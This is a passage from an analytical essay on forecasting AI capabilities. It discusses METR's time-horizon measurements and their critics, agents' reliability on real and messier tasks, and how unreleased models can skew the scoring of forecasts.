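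Kelly Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. This result is consistent with Naam's evidence on the level of capability.

But agents can fall short of an employee and still be very useful. OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their coding agents, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its computing power. In October the median researcher's agents cost about $2,400 a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Staff credited people with most of the key ideas behind the latest models, so the agents seem valuable mainly for carrying out ideas.

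### Realistic tasks and the 50% bar

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects to METR's tasks and concludes that its chart reveals almost nothing about whether AI will replace human knowledge workers. He takes much of his evidence from METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones. A computer can score every task, which leaves little room for judgement. No task involves other people or other AI agents, few require the model to use a limited resource sparingly, and very few penalise a mistake heavily. He also thinks METR used times from too few people, and that those people were too close to METR's own circle.

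METR agrees with much of Witkin's objection. It found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of running automatic tests. It expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. But it defends the slope of its trend, because it found similar exponential trends in other domains, though at different levels. If messy work also follows a similar trend, accepting Witkin's objection means moving a forecast date later by a fixed amount. However, a computer could also check the scores in those other domains, so they are weak evidence about work that depends on judgement.

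Mythos Preview's May result of about 16 hours alarmed many people online. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that a system that fails half the time is not reliable enough for most uses. He noted that the 80% horizon was much lower, that all the tasks were software tasks, and that software engineers' real projects can last months or years. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, an earlier essay with Ernest Davis on the first version of the chart, Marcus praised the technical report and the care behind the tasks but rejected human working time as a measure of difficulty. He also thought METR's publicity had left out the report's qualifications.

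Marcus is right that users often need a success rate above 50%. METR answers that the 50% and 80% trends have been very similar, so it expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace. If so, requiring a higher success rate delays the forecast date without changing the growth rate. But METR has not measured this at 95% or 99%, and OpenAI's records, in which the 80% horizon barely grew, give reason to doubt it.

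Fithian also found that failures tend to fall on the same tasks each time. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and was inconsistent on the rest. An employer who learns which tasks the model always completes can rely on it for those. This knowledge helps less with new kinds of task, because nobody knows in advance which group they are in.

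### METR's tests of messier work

METR has begun testing the kind of work its critics want tested. Its most precise attempt uses the NanoGPT speedrun, an open competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two in 82 recorded steps between May 2024 and 2026. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR compared people's progress with that of AI agents by cost. The "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value only on smaller budgets.

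METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and also had an AI model estimate the effort behind each step. Both methods suggested that each 1% gain in speed took about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. Six models then started from the record set in March 2026, with up to $10,000 per run for computing and running costs. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress once METR removed gains due to chance. GPT-5.5 improved speed by about 1% and Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%. The models' expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300.

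These results support the critics on the level of ability, since even the best model was worth its cost only on a small budget. Newer models also did better than older ones at an open-ended task. METR considers the human cost very uncertain, and six models are too few to fit a trend. In September, METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before release on five tasks, including a cheaper version of the speedrun and a test of conceptual argument, so a longer series may follow.

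The November test of designing evaluations had a similar result. Newsroom America reports that Opus 5.5 and other recent models were "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". METR's employees did not consider any single design useful, however. That is progress, but a forecaster cannot calculate a doubling time from two verbal grades. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Until someone has a series of numbers for such tasks, it will be hard to score either the claim that AI performance on them improves at METR's pace or the claim that it improves much more slowly.

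### When a system crosses the threshold in private

A correct forecast can count as wrong when release and testing hide what a model can do. METR's policy is to publish a time horizon once the model is public and METR can stand behind the estimate, so an unreleased model cannot affect how a question based on METR's chart resolves. Measuring even a public model typically takes at least one or two weeks.

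For example, one forecaster might give a 70% probability that some AI system will have a month-long horizon by the end of June 2027, while another gives 20%. A developer finishes training such a system in May and releases it in September, and METR publishes its horizon in October.

| Forecaster | Penalty if the question resolves on METR's chart in June | Penalty if it resolves on when the ability existed |
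|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 20% | 0.04 | 0.64 |

The forecaster who was right about the technology gets a much worse score. People who learned from many such cases would forecast later dates, and those dates would be wrong for anyone who needs to know when the ability exists.

Delaying the final scoring helps because late disclosures usually change a "no" to a "yes". In its November review, for example, METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold by 15 July. But waiting works only if someone eventually discloses when the threshold was crossed. If a developer never releases or describes a system, the answer stays "no".

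A forecaster can guard against this by publishing two probabilities, one for when the ability exists and one for when a public test shows it. The forecaster in the example might give 70% that a month-long horizon exists by the end of June and 40% that METR's chart shows one by then. The second forecast can be checked at the end of June, though the first may take years to resolve. Until then, readers can still see from the gap between the two how much masking the forecaster expected.
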